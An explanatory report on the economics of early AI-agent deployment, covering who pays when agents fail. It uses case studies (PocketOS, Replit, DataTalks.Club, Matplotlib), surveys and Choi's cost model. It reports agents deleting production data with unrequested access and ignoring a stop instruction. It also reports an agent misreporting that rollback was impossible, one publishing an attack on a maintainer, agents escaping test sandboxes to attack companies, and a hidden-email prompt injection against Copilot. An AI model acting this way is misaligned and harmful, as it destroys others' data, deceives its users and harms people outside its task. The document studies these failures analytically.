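# How early deployers of autonomous agents bear and externalize safety costs

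## Agents, their deployers and the kinds of safety cost

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans how to reach it, and carries out the plan through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write and release code, answer customers, issue refunds and move data between systems. When an agent fails, the company that uses it can lose money, and so can its customers and people who have dealt with neither. Other companies can also learn from the failure what to avoid. Economists have long studied both effects in older technologies, and their concepts apply to companies that deploy agents before anyone knows much about how they fail.

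### What separates an agent from a chatbot

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers could cover agents, reserves the word for systems that plan and then take "consequential actions in the world with limited or no human oversight". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a looser definition that analysts can apply to usage records. It counts any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. A coding assistant that asks permission before every edit meets the second definition but arguably not the first. Some of the disagreement among surveys of agent use probably comes from such differences in definition.

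An agent's mistakes can do harm directly because the agent has permission to act, whereas a person usually has to read a chatbot's text and act on it before harm follows. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. If a chatbot had suggested the same commands, the user could have refused to run them. Attackers can also exploit an agent's permissions. In another case the paper cites, security testers hid instructions in an email that led Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to give up sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

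Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, uses "authority exposure" to mean an agent's combined data access, reach across a firm's systems and delegated rights to act. Two firms can run the same model with very different exposure, because each decides what its agent can access and do. In a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary, and only 22% applied their access controls consistently.

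### The chain of parties

Harrow, an invented wholesaler of kitchen equipment, uses an agent on its order desk. Harrow is the deployer, the firm or person that uses an agent on its own systems or with its own customers. It buys the agent from a vendor, a firm that sells an agent or a part of one. That vendor rents the underlying language model from a model developer, which is also a vendor. A cloud provider hosts Harrow's order database.

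A customer asks the agent to cancel a duplicate order. The agent finds 300 other entries that look like duplicates, merges them, and gives them all the same delivery address. Harrow's staff spend a week rebuilding the order book from invoices. A restaurant postpones its opening because its ovens never arrive. The household at that address, which has never bought anything from Harrow, finds lorries blocking its drive. A rival wholesaler hears the story from a driver and stops its own agent from editing orders in bulk.

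| Party | Part in the example | What the failure costs it | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model and rents out access | Perhaps a lost account | How the model misjudged duplicates, if the records reach it |
| Agent vendor | Builds the agent around the model | A refund or a lost renewal | Which action went wrong, and which check was missing |
| Cloud provider | Hosts the database and its backups | Little | Whether bulk edits need a brake |
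| Deployer | Sets the goal and the permissions | A week's income, staff time, reputation | Most of the story |
| Customers | Place the orders | A late opening | That the order went astray |
| Strangers | None | A blocked drive | Almost nothing |
| Later adopters | Start using agents afterwards | Nothing | To forbid bulk edits, if they hear of it |

Real chains are often shorter, since some model developers sell their own agents. Trout and colleagues report that three model developers are behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single developer can be upstream of many deployers like Harrow. Even so, a developer may have only a limited view of what those deployers' agents are doing. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's software into a single session, so it sees many of its customers' agents as scattered actions without the context that connects them.

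### Four kinds of cost

The deployer pays for prevention whether or not anything goes wrong. The costs are testing before launch, monitoring afterwards, staff to approve actions, and the income lost by going slowly. The lost income is easy to overlook because it never appears on an invoice. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors and malfunctions. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that more than a third of local firms without AI worried about data privacy or security, and a similar share about accuracy or reliability. Price was among the reasons they gave least often for not using AI. Both surveys cover AI in general, and firms have more to worry about with an agent that has live permissions.

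Spending on prevention reduces losses. In Choi's model of a firm's decision, the chance of a security breach is α / (α + d), where α is the breadth of deployment and d is spending on defence. When the two are equal, the chance is one half, and tripling d from there cuts it to one quarter. Choi chose the formula for convenience and did not fit it to breach records. It is still plausible that wider use raises the risk unless spending keeps pace, and that each extra pound spent on defence reduces the risk by less than the one before.

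First-party losses are damage to the deployer's own data, systems, income or reputation, such as Harrow's lost week. Third-party losses are damage to anyone else, such as the restaurant and the household. One event often produces both, as when a coding agent deleted the database of the software firm PocketOS and left its customers without their records. The two labels describe who suffers the damage first, but the cost may shift afterwards. The restaurant may win compensation from Harrow, Harrow may recover some of it from the vendor, and an insurer may have to pay under an old policy that never mentions AI, which the trade calls silent coverage.

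Everyone shares the remaining costs. After a few incidents like Harrow's, customers of every wholesaler start phoning to confirm their orders. Careful deployers lose business because of careless ones. Banks and shops buy filters to guard against other people's agents. Each share of these costs is too small to claim, so no court will award damages for them, and they don't appear in any deployer's accounts.

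### Harmful and useful externalities

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Factory smoke is the textbook case. The household's blocked drive is an externality of Harrow's decision to let its agent edit orders in bulk, and so is the restaurant's delay, to the extent that Harrow doesn't pay for it. If the law made Harrow pay for the damage in full, Harrow would have a financial reason to prevent it.

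The rival wholesaler also received an externality, a useful one. It learned for free what Harrow had learned by losing a week's trade. Economists call this an information externality, meaning that others learn from one firm's experience without paying for it.

Such a lesson may still not be a public good. A public good, such as street lighting, has two properties: one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can easily shut others out. Knowledge always has the first property, but whether it has the second depends largely on the firm that holds it. Harrow can keep its logs private and require its vendor to stay silent, and its rival learned the lesson by luck, from a driver. Public safety knowledge means findings on how agents fail and what prevents it that anyone can obtain and use. It exists only if somebody writes the lesson down and releases it.

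A little algebra puts the two externalities side by side. Let B be the deployer's gain from the agent, P its spending on prevention and F its expected first-party losses. Let T be the third-party losses it expects to cause and not to pay for, S the costs spread over everyone, and V the value to others of what they learn. Leaving aside any gains to customers, the deployer goes ahead when

B > P + F,

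while deployment is worthwhile for everyone taken together when

B + V > P + F + T + S.

The two tests differ by V − (T + S). If the harm to others (T + S) exceeds the value of the lesson (V), firms will deploy agents that society would be better off without. If the lesson is worth more, firms will hold back from trials that society would want. Nobody has measured V, T or S for agents, so the sign of the difference is unknown, and it surely varies from one use to another. Even where the totals balance, the people harmed are not the people who benefit. The household with lorries in its drive gets nothing from the rival's improved permissions. V also depends on disclosure, because a failure that stays secret has the same T but almost no V.

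### How a new technology spreads

Later adopters exist because firms take up a technology at different times. Plotted over the years, the share of users usually traces an S: a slow start, a steep middle, a flat top. Zvi Griliches, in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), fitted such curves to the spread of new maize seed across American states, with the formula

share at time t = C / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where C is the ceiling, b the speed, and a fixes the starting date. Differences in profit explained much of why some regions moved sooner and faster than others. Everett Rogers, in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), cut the curve into groups of people: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), an early majority and a late majority (34% each), and laggards (the last 16%). "Early deployer" is a looser term than any of these. It means a firm that uses agents before much is known about how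 they fail, whatever its percentile.

Griliches's curves show how quickly farmers adopted, but not what they learned from one another. In *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (1995), Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig tested for such learning using records from Indian farming households during the Green Revolution. Not knowing how to manage the new high-yield seeds held farmers back, but this barrier shrank with experience. Both a farmer's own experience and that of neighbours raised the farmer's profits. Farmers did not fully count their neighbours' gains when deciding whether to plant, which made free-riding on other people's trials possible.

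Agents fit this picture imperfectly, because firms often can't observe each other the way neighbouring farmers can. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey in which around 80% of firms underestimated how many others of their own sector, country and size used AI, by about 18 percentage points on average. Firms that misjudge how many of their peers use AI are unlikely to know what went wrong for those that do. Agents also change quickly, while seed stays the same from one season to the next. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months, so a lesson about last year's agent may not hold for this year's.

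### Which firms run agents, and how freely

Official statistics are the most representative, but the main ones count AI of every kind, not just agents. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50% to 60%. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) put the share at about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023, but only a tenth of the businesses using AI described their use as extensive. Surveys of senior executives give far higher numbers, around 78% of American firms and 71% of British ones according to the ONS, because executives count any use anywhere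 in the company.

Figures for agents alone are scarcer. The British government's survey of early 2025 found that 16% of businesses used AI, and Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that 7% of those businesses used agents. That is about 1% of all businesses, and the figure is nearly two years old.

Finance has moved much further. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed regulated firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of those outside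 systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. The percentages are rough because they come from self-reports by about 100 firms.

CIO Dive reports a very different result from a June 2026 Cloud Security Alliance study based on a different question. In that study, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and 93% of those gave them autonomy. This and the earlier result can both be true if most firms grant agents some autonomy but almost none grant them much.

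Usage records don't depend on how respondents interpret a word, but they cover only one company's customers. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent) from late 2025 and early 2026 and had its own model classify them. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% (about 8,000 calls) looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The share of calls with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

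The same study followed users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as they gained experience. Newcomers let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which works for mistakes that a person can catch in time.

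Consultancies and trade publications report higher and more volatile figures. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers firms that already deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents change live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a steep drop in one month may partly reflect a change in who responded.

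By late 2026, supervised agents were widely used in large companies and in finance, but few firms had given agents wide authority. Those few were running trials whose results mattered to all the others. Who pays when a trial goes wrong depends on contracts, courts and insurers, and people outside the firm can learn from it only if they see the record.

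## Who paid when deployed agents failed

The deletion of the PocketOS database in April 2026 is probably the best-documented failure of a deployed agent, because the company's founder and its cloud provider both published detailed accounts. PocketOS is a small company whose software helps rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, manage reservations, payments, vehicles and customer records. It had deployed Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, the cloud provider, hosted the database. The drivers who had booked cars had dealt only with the rental firms and had probably never heard of PocketOS.

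### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the day after it happened, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the agent was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its login details did not match those the system expected. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway's servers.

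To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs that send commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, and Crane hadn't realised that it could also delete live data.

The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete the volume that held the production database, the live records that the rental firms were using. Railway's API carried out the command immediately, without requiring confirmation, and the backups that PocketOS could see in its account disappeared along with the volume. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

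When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane called this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a fluent account of its reasons afterwards whether or not those reasons played any part. The interviewer in ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* raised this problem with Crane and recommended relying on session logs instead. ServiceNow has an interest here because it sells software for controlling agents, but the advice is sound. Crane showed the interviewer the log and the file that had held the token.

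Crane and Railway disagree about why the token had so much power. Crane wrote that Railway gave customers no way to limit what a token could do. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that customers could already create tokens limited to one project or one environment, and that the PocketOS token had the widest scope available. He conceded that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and steered people towards more access than they needed. He also acknowledged that anyone who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect immediately.

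Several parties could easily have prevented the loss. PocketOS could have stored the token where the agent couldn't access it. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but they didn't stop this one. Railway could have applied the 48-hour delay everywhere, as it did within days of the deletion.

### How long the data was gone

Published accounts differ on how much PocketOS lost. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that compiles AI incidents from the news. Its AI-generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Statements from Crane and Railway support a milder account.

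In his post of Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored its service from a three-month-old backup. The rental firms could use the software again, but reservations and new customer accounts from the previous three months were missing. Crane didn't state how long the software had been down in total.

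Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday, although Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows one of Crane's posts about the recovery dated Monday 27 April, possibly because of time zones. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quoted Crane's announcement that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had "stepped in fast" and got the data back within 30 minutes. Cooper gave the same figure, counting from when he and Crane made contact. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had "all their data" again. PocketOS therefore seems to have lost nothing permanently, but it went without three months of records for about two days.

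Railway could recover the data because it keeps separate off-site copies in case of events such as hardware failure. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so Crane could not see that any data had survived, and a repair that took half an hour came two days late. It isn't clear when Cooper first knew of the problem. Crane quoted an early reply from him on X, but later in the same post complained that he had not responded publicly. Most of the harm to the rental firms came from this delay, because drivers who had booked cars for Saturday arrived before the data was restored.

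### Who bore the PocketOS losses

PocketOS's main loss was its founder's time. Crane spent all of Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He expected weeks of further work, because the billing system was still charging newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database. Sunday's recovery presumably shortened that work, but it may also have created more, since PocketOS now had to merge the recovered records with whatever its customers had entered over the weekend. Crane also consulted lawyers. He did not say how much money any of this cost.

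The rental firms had no say in PocketOS's choice of agent or in where it kept its tokens. On Saturday morning people came to collect cars, and staff had no record of who they were. Crane said all his customers were doing emergency manual work, but he didn't say how many customers he had. To take invented figures, if a hundred firms each lost eight hours of work at $30 an hour, the labour alone would cost them $24,000, before any lost rentals. This suggests that the customers' combined loss could easily exceed the deployer's own.

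The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, names PocketOS's customers as a harmed party. Some of the drivers those customers served must have waited at a counter while staff searched old emails, and a few may have gone without a car. Crane mentioned the drivers only as people who turned up.

Railway spent staff time on the recovery and then on changing its product. It now delays deletions made through the API by 48 hours, and it also delays deleting backups. Cooper told ABC News that the improvements under discussion were already in development, so the incident may have brought some of this work forward without adding much to it.

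The damage to Railway's reputation is harder to judge. Crane's post, which urged other customers to reconsider using Railway, drew more than 6.8 million views by ABC's count. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer writing as sungkhum asked whether the company would fix the weaknesses Crane had described. Someone replied that they had added a second set of backups after reading Crane's post. This took them a little time and storage, and other Railway customers may have done the same.

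Cursor and Anthropic seem to have lost the least. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company about its part in the deletion. Crane said he would keep using AI every day and that "you'd be stupid not to", so the AI industry doesn't appear to have lost even the customer who was harmed. He might still recover something from his vendors, but contracts for such services commonly limit what a vendor has to pay.

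### The Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a company that runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app with the agent and had told it to stop making changes before the deletion. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Replit at that time used one database for both testing and live data, so changes the agent made while testing could affect the real records.

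The agent's output falsely indicated that Replit could not roll the database back to an earlier version, which gave Lemkin good reason to treat the loss as permanent. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

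Lemkin had put more than 100 hours into the app. He had also run up $607.70 in usage charges in three and a half days, on top of his $25-a-month plan, and at least $200 more the next day. He would have owed these charges even if nothing had gone wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, nevertheless promised a refund "for the trouble", according to NDTV (2025), though he named no amount. Here the vendor offered to share the deployer's loss without a lawsuit.

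Replit's staff also worked over a weekend to start separating test databases from live ones, and the company's documentation now describes separate databases as the normal arrangement. People outside the two companies probably lost very little. Lemkin was still building the app, so few members of the SaaStr community could have depended on it, and the executives listed in the database had no reason to notice that their records were temporarily missing.

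The deletion at DataTalks.Club did affect outsiders. DataTalks.Club offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning, and its founder, Alexey Grigorev, keeps students' work on a platform hosted on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Writing as alexeyondata, he described the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a different website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records what it has built in a state file.

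Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left Terraform's state file, which lists the infrastructure it manages, on the old one. Without that file, Terraform began creating a second copy of everything. He stopped it and told the agent to remove only the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied over the old state file, which described the live course platform, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. The agent then proposed deleting everything listed in the state file at once, and Grigorev let it proceed.

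The platform went down at about 11 pm on 26 February 2026. Two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards disappeared, along with the automatic snapshots. Grigorev's AWS plan didn't let him open a technical support ticket, so he upgraded, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Support staff answered within 40 minutes and found a snapshot that customers couldn't see. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and Grigorev recovered all 1,943,200 rows of one table.

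Grigorev therefore spent a night and a day on repairs, took on a larger bill and had to build new safeguards, including a nightly routine that restores a backup and checks that it works. He had put the new site on the same infrastructure as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised keeping the two apart. Separating them would probably have protected the live database. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he took the blame because he had seen the command and hadn't stopped it.

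The accident also cut off students on Grigorev's current data engineering course from the platform for a day, while they were working through the last modules. AWS spent staff time on the recovery, and the higher support fee covered at least part of that. Nothing in Grigorev's account suggests that the accident cost Anthropic anything.

In all three deletions, the data was restored from a copy that the deployer had good reason to think was gone. Replit's rollback worked after the agent's output had ruled it out, AWS had a hidden snapshot, and Railway had disaster backups. None of the deployers had planned on having these copies, so the losses could easily have been much larger.

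A later exchange on Railway's forum shows that recovery can depend on how the data was deleted. A children's science education business in Atlantic Canada had lost its live database to an accidental command, which may not have come from an agent. In a post titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the business asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received. A reply explained that the two cases were very different. The PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps snapshots to protect against such events in its own infrastructure. The Canadian business's volume was still there, but a command inside the database had emptied it.

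### People outside the chain

Unlike PocketOS's drivers and Grigorev's students, Scott Shambaugh had not chosen to deal with anyone in the chain. He is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and he wrote about the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). In February 2026 an agent submitted a change to the library's code, which Shambaugh rejected under the project's policy on AI contributions. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name, accused him of prejudice and speculated about his motives.

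Shambaugh hadn't bought the agent or agreed to work with it, and he had no contract with whoever was running it. He spent time answering the accusations and bore whatever damage the post did to his standing among people who read only the attack. The deployer seems to have paid nothing beyond the agent's running costs. When the post appeared, Shambaugh didn't know who the deployer was, whereas PocketOS's customers knew whom to call. A person in Shambaugh's position can't ask for compensation, whatever the law would allow, until somebody identifies the deployer.

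Large platforms can pass losses to many people at once. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) lists an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user data for two hours, and a support chatbot at Instagram, which Meta owns, that let hackers take over thousands of accounts. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* attributes the data exposure to an engineer who followed an agent's advice without checking it. In both cases the users had accepted the platform's terms but had no influence over which agents it used or how.

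Model developers can be early deployers themselves. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had left test environments and attacked outside companies that had no part in the tests. The developers were running the tests, so they were both vendor and deployer. They reported no damage.

An attack that does no damage can still be expensive for its target. Once a company learns of an intrusion, its security staff have to find out what the intruder reached, replace passwords and keys, and check that nothing harmful remains. The developers must also have spent money investigating the escapes and tightening their test environments. But unless they reimbursed the targeted companies, those companies paid part of the cost of testing someone else's product.

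### The costs by payer

The table shows who bore which costs in each case. "None reported" means that the published accounts mention no costs, though there may have been some.

| Case | Deployer | Customers, and their customers | Cloud provider | Agent vendor and model developer | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Founder's weekend, repair of records, legal advice | Rental firms: a Saturday of manual work. Drivers: probably delays | Railway: recovery, product changes, bad publicity | Cursor and Anthropic: bad publicity at most | Other Railway customers: extra backups |
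| Replit, July 2025 | Lemkin's time | Probably few, as the app was unfinished | None reported | Replit: promised refund, weekend repairs, bad publicity | None reported |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | A night and a day of repairs, about 10% on the cloud bill, new safeguards | Students: a day without the platform | AWS: staff time, partly covered by a fee | None reported | None reported |
| Matplotlib, February 2026 | None reported | None | None reported | None reported | Shambaugh: time and reputation |
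| Test-environment escapes, 2026 | Developers: probably investigation and tighter tests | None reported | None reported | The same firms as the deployers | Attacked companies: probably security checks |

Grigorev's 10% is the only loss in the table with a number attached, and it is a share of a bill whose size he didn't give. Lemkin's usage charges are exact, but they measure what he spent on the agent, not what its failure cost him.

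Nobody measured the rental firms' labour, the drivers' delays, the students' lost day, the harm to Shambaugh's reputation, the attacked companies' security work or the precautions other people took after reading the news. Nearly all of these fell on people other than the deployer. A car rental clerk who spends a morning searching old emails has little reason to bill anyone for the time, and the deployer has no records from which to calculate it. The accounts give a rough idea of F, the deployer's own losses in the earlier comparison of private and social costs, but almost no idea of T, the losses to third parties, or S, the losses to everyone.

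These cases are also not representative of all failures, because Crane, Lemkin and Grigorev were founders who chose to publish what had happened and could do so without asking a legal department. A large company has more reason to keep quiet. Aaron Rose of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that "many more incidents" were unfolding quietly inside businesses. His employer sells protection against them, but the claim is plausible. Crane himself listed lesser-known complaints about Cursor, including a user whose dissertation an agent had deleted and a $57,000 deletion from a website's content system. Three publicised cases of similar deletions in nine months are too few to show whether deployers learn from one another.

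Publicity probably skews the apparent severity of these failures in both directions. A database deleted in nine seconds makes a better story than an agent that gets invoices slightly wrong for months, even if the invoice errors cost more in the end. But a company that never recovered its data may have closed, or may not want to discuss it.

Incident records can also introduce errors. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, another AI-generated entry, lists the DataTalks.Club records as lost, although Grigorev recovered them all. Adding up such entries would overstate these deployers' losses and still miss most of their customers' losses.

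## Why a deployer's own losses understate the total cost

When a deployer decides how widely to use agents and how much to spend on security, it counts the losses it expects to pay for. It counts losses to others, such as PocketOS's rental firms, only if someone is likely to make it pay for them. Economic models can show how leaving out these losses distorts the decision, but not how often this happens.

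### The deployer's choice in Choi's model

Choi models a firm that makes two choices together: how broadly to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. It picks the pair that gives the highest profit, where profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] · λαθ − d.

θ is the capability of the AI, and μ is the firm's readiness to use it, which comes from things like standardised processes and redesigned work. Each unit of deployment earns θ + μ. If the firm deploys α units, it loses α²/2 to reorganising and coordinating, and this loss grows faster than deployment does. Without security risk, the firm would stop at α = θ + μ, where one more unit would lose as much as it earned.

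The third term, the expected loss from security breaches, is the chance of a breach, α/(α + d), times the damage it would do, λαθ. The severity λ is low in a firm that has isolated its systems so that an intruder in one can't reach the others. Choi treats λ as fixed in the short run because isolating systems takes years. Damage also grows with α, because a breach can spread further in a firm that uses AI widely, and with θ, because Choi assumes that more capable agents get wider access. The last term, d, is the cost of monitoring, detecting and responding to attacks.

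To solve the problem, hold deployment fixed and consider one more dollar of security. It cuts the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². The firm keeps spending until this saving has fallen to exactly one dollar, which happens when α + d = α√(λθ), or

d = α(√(λθ) − 1).

This holds when λθ is greater than 1. Otherwise even the first dollar saves no more than it costs, and the firm spends nothing.

With this level of security, the chance of a breach is 1/√(λθ) and the expected loss is α√(λθ). Loss and security spending together come to α(2√(λθ) − 1). Profit is then (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2, which is highest at

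α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

If θ = 4, μ = 3 and λ = 2.25, then λθ is 9 and its square root is 3, so the firm chooses α = 4 + 3 + 1 − 6 = 2 and d = 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. Without risk it would have chosen α = 7, so the risk of a breach cuts deployment by more than two-thirds. The firm still accepts a one-in-three chance of a breach because lowering it further would cost more than it saved. The units are arbitrary, and α is an index of how intensively the firm uses AI, not a share of its work.

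### When outsiders bear part of the loss

Suppose that for every dollar the firm loses in a breach, outsiders lose another 44 cents. Someone choosing on everyone's behalf would solve the same problem with λ multiplied by 1.44. The square root of 1.44 × 9 is 3.6, so the best level of deployment is 8 − 7.2 = 0.8, and security spending per unit of deployment rises from 2 to 2.6. The table also shows the best choice for a regulator who can cap deployment but can't control what the firm spends on security.

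| | Firm decides alone | Best for everyone | Regulator caps deployment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, α | 2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Security per unit, d/α | 2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Chance of a breach | 33% | 28% | 33% |
| Firm's profit | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Expected loss to outsiders | 2.64 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Total | −0.64 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Left to itself, the firm deploys, because its gain (B = 12) exceeds its spending on prevention (P = 4) plus its own expected loss (F = 6), leaving a profit of 2. Deployment also imposes an expected loss of 2.64 on third parties (T), which brings the total to −0.64. Deployment on this scale would therefore be better than none only if the lessons for others were worth more than 0.64.

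The regulator's cap is lower than 0.8 because the firm still spends only 2 per unit on security, which leaves each unit more dangerous than it should be. Choi therefore regards limits on deployment as a fallback and prefers rules that reduce the damage a breach can do, such as requirements to restrict access. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman similarly find that private firms adopt too fast in a model where society is still learning how dangerous a technology is.

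The 44% figure is invented, and the true one could be far higher, as the PocketOS case suggests. With the numbers above, the best level of deployment falls to zero once outsiders lose about 78 cents for each dollar the firm loses.

How the harm is split between the firm and others matters even when the total stays the same. If the total severity remains 2.25 but the firm bears only 0.2 of it, λθ is 0.8 from the firm's point of view, so the firm spends nothing on security. Choi's formula for this case, α = μ + θ(1 − λ), then gives a deployment of 6.2, while the best choice for everyone would be a deployment of 2 with security spending of 4. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh is an extreme case, since its deployer had no apparent financial reason to restrain it.

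### How better AI can lead to less deployment

In the profit formula, greater capability raises both what each unit of deployment earns and the damage from a breach. The second effect depends on Choi's assumption that firms give more capable agents wider access before they have the controls to contain them. A firm might let a weak agent draft replies to customers but let a strong one issue refunds and edit accounts.

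Under this assumption, a small increase in θ raises earnings at a rate of 1 per unit of deployment and raises the combined cost of breaches and security at a rate of √(λ/θ). When θ is smaller than λ, the cost grows faster than earnings, so the firm deploys less AI as the AI gets better. Choi calls this the deployment paradox, and it can occur only when λ is above 1.

With λ = 2.25 and μ = 3 as before, a firm using AI of capability 1 chooses a deployment of 2. Deployment falls to its lowest level, 1.75, at capability 2.25. At capability 4 the firm chooses 2 again and earns the same profit as at capability 1, but its security bill is four times as large. The firm in the main worked example is therefore past the lowest point, and further improvements in AI would lead it to deploy more. But a firm at capability 1 that could upgrade only to capability 3 would refuse, because its profit would fall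 from 2 to about 1.6.

Choi illustrates the paradox with IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach, setting λ to 1 at the global average of $4.88 million. This gives retail a λ of 0.71, financial services 1.25 and health care 2. On this scale, retailers always deploy more as AI improves, while health care firms deploy less until capability reaches 2. The ranking of industries is informative, but the cut-off is not, because the thresholds depend on the choice of scale, as Choi acknowledges. If the global average corresponded to a λ of 0.4, health care would be at 0.8 and no industry would show the paradox.

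The paradox weakens or disappears if firms can improve their agents without widening access. Suppose the firm in the main example gave its agent of capability 4 only the access it would give to one of capability 1. It would deploy 5 instead of 2 and spend 2.5 on security instead of 4. The socially optimal deployment would be 4.4, so the gap between private and social choices would also narrow. Restricting access looks attractive here because the calculation leaves out its cost. Choi adds this cost in an extension and finds that, if it rises steeply enough, a firm can rationally tolerate poor controls for a long time.

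### Surveys of agents' access

Several surveys suggest that agents have more access than they need. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) is the source of Choi's 74% figure, which is the share of respondents who agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary. This is the opinion of people who work with these systems, not a measurement of anyone's permissions. The sample was 228 IT and security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*

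ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that, in the same survey, 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Both practices make it harder to tell afterwards who did what. Only 18% of respondents said they based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions, according to a Cloud Security Alliance article about the results.

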